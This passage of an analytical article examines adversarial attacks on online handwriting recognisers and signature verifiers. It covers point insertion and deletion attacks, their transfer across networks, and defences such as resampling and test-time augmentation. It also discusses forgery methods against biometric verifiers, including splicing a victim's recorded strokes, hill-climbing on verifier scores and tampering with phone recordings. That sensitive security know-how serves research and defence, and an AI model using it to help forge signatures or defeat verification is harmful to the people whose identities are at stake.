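Inserting a midpoint never changes the drawn line, so all the visible damage comes from deleting points on bends. With 50 points, deleting the one at the corner would make the line miss the corner by only about 0.06 units. But Tamura and colleagues observe that the points chosen by salience tend to be next to each other, and deleting the nine points around the corner would make the line miss it by about 0.29 units, or 14% of the letter's height.

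Deleting or inserting points also changes the pen's apparent speed. Many recordings store only positions, so the spacing between points shows how fast the pen moved. If the points are 1 mm apart at 100 points a second, the pen seems to move at 100 mm/s. Deleting a point raises the speed there to 200 mm/s, and inserting one midway between two others lowers it to 50 mm/s. A network trained on natural movement may respond to either change even when the drawing stays the same.

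### What happened to Chinese characters

The hardest test used 224,559 recorded Chinese characters from 3,755 classes. Tamura and colleagues computed every attack on one convolutional network, the surrogate, and submitted the altered characters once to three other networks, without feedback. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent and the SSIM between drawings of the original and altered characters.

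| Attack | Surrogate | Second convolutional network | Recurrent network | Transformer | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 96.3 | – |
| Fast gradient, one step | 65.2 | 78.5 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 0.585 |
| PGD | 53.8 | 75.2 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 0.594 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.71 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 0.812 |
| Smoothed gradient | 85.3 | 89.9 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 0.564 |
| Inserting and deleting points | 29.2 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 0.618 |

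With full access to the surrogate, the Carlini-Wagner attack removed nearly all of its accuracy and changed the drawings least. It transferred poorly to the recurrent network and the transformer, as it did to hidden networks in the offline signature experiments. Point editing was weaker on the surrogate but cut the accuracy of the three unseen networks to between 48% and 54%. The best attacks that add noise, including some variants not in the table, left their accuracy at 74%, 90% and 90%.

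On Chinese characters, the smoothed-gradient attack is the weakest of all, although the paper calls it the strongest of these rivals. Under point editing, the transformer lost 48 percentage points and the second convolutional network lost 42, which contradicts the paper's claim that the attack transfers better to that network than to other designs. Similarity between convolutional networks therefore poorly explains why the attack transfers.

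The attacks had different limits. On Chinese characters, most of the noise attacks could move a coordinate by at most 0.03, and the surrogate model still recognized more than half of the characters after PGD. An attack that fails on the surrogate is unlikely to fool other models. Point editing had a limit on the number of rounds but none on distance.

This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. PGD lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 41 points and the transformer's by 6, so about a seventh of the damage carried over. Point editing lowered them by 66 and 48 points, so about three quarters carried over. A fairer test would equalize the damage to the surrogate, either by raising PGD's noise limit or by stopping the edits earlier.

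The networks also seem to have been trained on the same data. In the 2019 signature tests, transfer was much harder when the attacker's network had been trained on different writers, and nobody seems to have repeated that test with point editing.

### Timing or shape?

Tamura and colleagues say that point editing leaves the visible trace largely unchanged, which fits their Unipen results better than their Chinese ones. The altered Unipen digits and capital letters had average SSIMs of 0.75 and 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.58 for the noise attacks other than Carlini-Wagner. On Chinese characters, point editing averaged 0.62, only slightly above the 0.56 to 0.59 of those same attacks. Point editing therefore seems to have changed the Chinese characters most, and its transfer results are also strongest on them.

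A low SSIM doesn't necessarily mean that a character is hard to read. But Chinese characters have many corners and short strokes, so cutting off corners could remove something a reader needs to recognize the character. Some of the errors might therefore be reasonable readings of characters that had changed. Tamura and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

The results for digits also suggest that shape matters. "1" was one of the two hardest digits to attack, and "6", "8" and "9" were the easiest. This may be because deleting points flattens a loop but doesn't alter a straight line. That can't be the full explanation, because "5" was also hard to attack and it has both a curve and corners.

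Some characters, however, needed only one insertion and one deletion. The published examples look nearly identical to the originals, so the network must have relied heavily on a detail that readers barely notice. Point editing also caused different errors from PGD and Carlini-Wagner. It tended to turn a "2" into a "4", while the other two tended to turn it into a "7".

An easy way to separate timing from shape would be to draw each altered character as an image and give it to an offline recogniser. If the recogniser reads it correctly, the attack probably worked through timing, but if it fails too, the deletions may have damaged the character itself. Deleting the same number of points at random would be an even simpler control. Tamura and colleagues did compare salience with selecting points by the size of the gradient. On digits, the gradient rule left the recurrent network's accuracy at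 88.8%, compared with 70.2% for salience, but it also changed the drawings less, so the two attacks weren't equally strong.

### Resampling, redrawing and other defences

A recogniser can undo some of these edits by resampling, which means placing new points at equal distances along the drawn path. In the harmless version of the L, the attack inserted (0, 1.5) and deleted (1, 0). The line is still 4 units long, so resampling it to five points puts one at every unit and restores the original sequence exactly.

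Resampling can't restore the missing corner. The path with the diagonal is $1 + \sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 3.41$ units long, and resampling places its middle point at (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0). Because resampling removes the changes in timing and keeps the changes in shape, testing it would also show how much of the attack depends on each.

The Unipen recordings all had 50 points before the attack, but Tamura and colleagues didn't resample them again afterwards. In a deployed system, the recogniser would resample an attacker's changes if they were made to the file before it was prepared, but not if they were made to the prepared sequence.

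Resampling suits character recognition, where pen speed matters little, but it discards the speed information that was supposed to make online signature verification safer. A verifier could judge speed from the original recording and shape from a resampled copy, and reject a signature if either looks wrong.

Yoh Yamashita and Brian Kenji Iwana proposed another defence in a 2024 conference paper, *Test Time Augmentation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting*. Tamura and colleagues credit that work with showing that noise on the coordinates fools online recognisers. Test-time augmentation makes several altered copies of an input and combines the network's answers, for example by averaging them:

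$$\hat y = \arg\max_c\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_c\big(t_i(X)\big).$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$, and each $t_i$ is a small transformation, such as rotating the path or stretching part of it in time. If a change works only for the exact path the attacker prepared, the network should still label most of the transformed copies correctly. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) studied the same idea for images. An attacker who knows the transformations can average the gradient over them, as with the random defences for offline systems.

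Yamashita and Iwana later studied time warping as a way to make networks more robust, according to a publication list from Kyushu University. Time warping stretches some parts of a sequence and compresses others, which is similar to inserting and deleting points. A network trained on warped copies might therefore resist point editing. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Tamura and colleagues name defences against their attack as future work.

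### Attacks on verifiers: copying, searching and gradients

Attacks on online verification began well before the recent attacks on character recognition. Most either imitate the target's handwriting or use the verifier's feedback to search for an input it will accept.

In *The Effectiveness of Generative Attacks on an Online Handwriting Biometric*, Lopresti and Raim (2005) combined imitation with a search. They attacked a system that turns a handwritten passphrase into 24 whole numbers, based on features such as the number of strokes, the total writing time and the average speed. A device could use these numbers as a key to protect stored files. In their scenario, the attacker knows the passphrase, has recordings of the victim writing other text, and can test guesses without anyone noticing.

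Each forgery consisted of letters and short groups of letters cut from the pen recordings and joined to spell the passphrase. The pieces shared a common baseline and had suitable timestamps, but the joins were not smoothed. If the numbers calculated from the forgery were wrong, a computer tried nearby values for up to 60 seconds.

| What the attacker submitted | Average number of wrong values, out of 24 | Accepted after the search (%) |
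|---|---|---|
| Other writer, different passphrase | 21 | 0 |
| Other writer, correct passphrase | 18.6 | 0 |
| Victim's writing, different passphrase | 20.1 | 0 |
| Passphrase joined from the victim's recordings | 5.9 | 49 |

Imitation alone got only 5% of the joined passphrases right. The other 44 percentage points came from the search, which changed the numbers without producing handwriting that matched them. The search would be no use to an attacker who had to write on a bank's tablet and had three attempts.

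A rough count shows why the imitation was still essential. Lopresti and Raim found that a wrong value was generally within 2 of the right one, which leaves four alternatives. With five wrong values there are

$$\binom{24}{5}\times 4^5 \approx 43.5 \text{ million}$$

combinations to try. Their desktop computer checked 540,000 a second, so it needed about 80 seconds for these and only about 5 seconds for all combinations with four or fewer wrong values. With 19 wrong values, about the average for the other writer, the same search would take nearly 700 years.

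The 49% therefore depends on the speed of a 2005 computer. A computer a thousand times faster could try every combination with up to seven wrong values in about 12 seconds, which would probably break well over half of the joined passphrases. However, the experiment used only 154 samples from two writers, Lopresti and Raim themselves. The 0% for the other writer is also weak evidence of how skilled forgers would do, because that person only wrote the same phrase and didn't practise copying the victim's hand.

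Hill-climbing attacks need no recording of the victim if the verifier reveals its score. The attacker submits a signature, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the score rises and tries again. Bird cites work from the Autonomous University of Madrid in which a Bayesian hill-climbing attack beat a signature verifier 95% of the time. Such a success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the verifier allows. *A Study on Vulnerability in On-line Writer Verification System* (2005) had already proposed attacks that use a verifier's results or its stored templates. *Hill-Climbing Attacks and Robust Online Signature Verification Algorithm against Hill-Climbing Attacks* (Muramatsu, 2010) presents a verifier designed to withstand hill-climbing.

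A hill-climbing attack can succeed without imitating the victim's signature. Many different pen paths have the same writing time, average speed and number of strokes, so a verifier that checks only such measures might accept a meaningless scribble. In 2018, Ferrer, Diaz and colleagues attacked online verification with synthetic signatures, which are closer to imitation.

Gradient attacks on online signature verifiers are hard to find in the literature, even from 2025 and 2026. The results on recorded characters suggest that such attacks would at least make neural verifiers reject genuine signatures when the attacker has full access to the verifier. They give much less reason to expect false acceptances, because all the published attacks on recorded characters counted any wrong label as a success.

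### Does recording the movement make verification safer?

The usual argument for online verification is that a forger can see a signature but not how the person wrote it. This holds against a forger working from a picture, because a slow, careful tracing can look right on paper and still have the wrong speed throughout.

Software can narrow that gap by recovering the path of the pen from an image. *Strokes Trajectory Recovery for Unconstrained Handwritten Documents* (2023) describes a network that does this. The paper checks the results by drawing the recovered path as a new image, comparing it with the original and testing whether text recognition software reads the same words in both. These checks depend on shape, so a path with completely wrong timing can pass them. A forger would still have to guess the pen's speed, perhaps from the way other people write similar strokes.

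The argument is much weaker against someone who has a recording, because the recording contains the movement. Lopresti and Raim's attack copied the victim's timing as well as the shape of the letters. An attacker who has recorded a complete signature could submit it again, perhaps with small variations so that it doesn't exactly match an earlier submission. A leak of stored recordings would therefore do more harm than a leak of scans, and customers can't easily change how they sign.

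An attacker's options depend on who controls the recording device. In a branch, the bank owns the tablet and the customer has to sign with a real pen, which cannot delete recorded points. An attacker could try to speed up at a chosen moment, but no human hand can make a jump that lasts a hundredth of a second, though a writing machine might come closer. Bird's robots wrote only on paper, but a machine holding a tablet's pen could in principle reproduce a signature's speed as well as its shape, and perhaps its pressure.

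When customers sign on their own phones, the bank receives the recorded movement from a device it doesn't control. Someone who tampers with the app can add or delete points, or replace the whole recording. Encrypting the connection stops outsiders from changing the data on the way, but it doesn't help if the sender is the attacker. That attacker can fake the movement along with the rest of the data, and can alter the timing without changing how the signature looks.

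Timestamps make careless edits easy to detect. If a tablet records a point every 10 milliseconds, deleting one leaves a 20-millisecond gap. Rewriting all the later timestamps closes the gap, but the pen then appears to cover twice the distance in one interval. A verifier could look for such jumps, although fast writers and unreliable tablets would also produce some in genuine recordings.

Online verification is therefore probably safer than checking a scan when the customer signs on a bank's own tablet and the attacker has only seen the signature. There is no good evidence that it is safer on a phone the attacker controls. The published experiments can't show the size of any difference, because none attacks the same signatures both as pen recordings and as images.

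### A fair comparison

Such an experiment is possible with a digital pen that writes in ink. The pen records its own movement as it writes each character or signature, and the marks it leaves on paper can be scanned. The CASIA collections of Chinese handwriting would be a natural starting point because their writers used such pens.

To compare the two types of input, researchers would train one group of networks on pen recordings and another on scans, with the same writers, classes and number of examples. The two groups should have similar accuracy on unaltered characters, because a weak recogniser could make its whole type of input look vulnerable. Each attack would have to work both with full access to the target network and through a surrogate network trained on different people's handwriting.

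Matching the limits is the difficult part, because nobody can convert 5 grey levels into 0.03 units of pen movement. Even for recordings alone, the usual norms can mislead. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) argues that norm limits borrowed from images suit time series badly, and uses dynamic time warping (DTW) instead. DTW allows a point in one sequence to match an earlier or later point in the other, and finds the matching with the smallest total distance:

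$$D(i,j) = \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

An attacker could alter a straight stroke of 50 points, spaced 0.08 apart, by inserting a midpoint between the first two points and deleting the second-last one. This moves nearly every point one place along the list, so comparing the sequences place by place gives a total distance of about 3.8. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines the points up again and gives only 0.12. The drawing hasn't changed, so the DTW distance is much closer to what a person would see.

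Dynamic time warping (DTW) distances between pen recordings can't be compared directly with changes in an image's grey levels, but human readers could provide a common scale. Researchers would show readers an original and an altered version side by side and ask which one had been altered. The pen recordings would be drawn in the same ink style as the scans. Researchers would adjust the strength of each attack until readers chose correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty, and then compare the attacks' success rates at those strengths. Other readers, who hadn't seen the originals, would check that the altered characters still had the same meaning.

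Changes to timing need their own limit, because readers can't see timing in a drawing. A person's signing speed varies, so their repeated signatures would give a natural range. An attack kept within that range would have to fool the verifier using only timing that is normal for the real signer. Tests of verifiers should also report false rejections and false acceptances separately, and record whether the attacker used a pen or edited the file.
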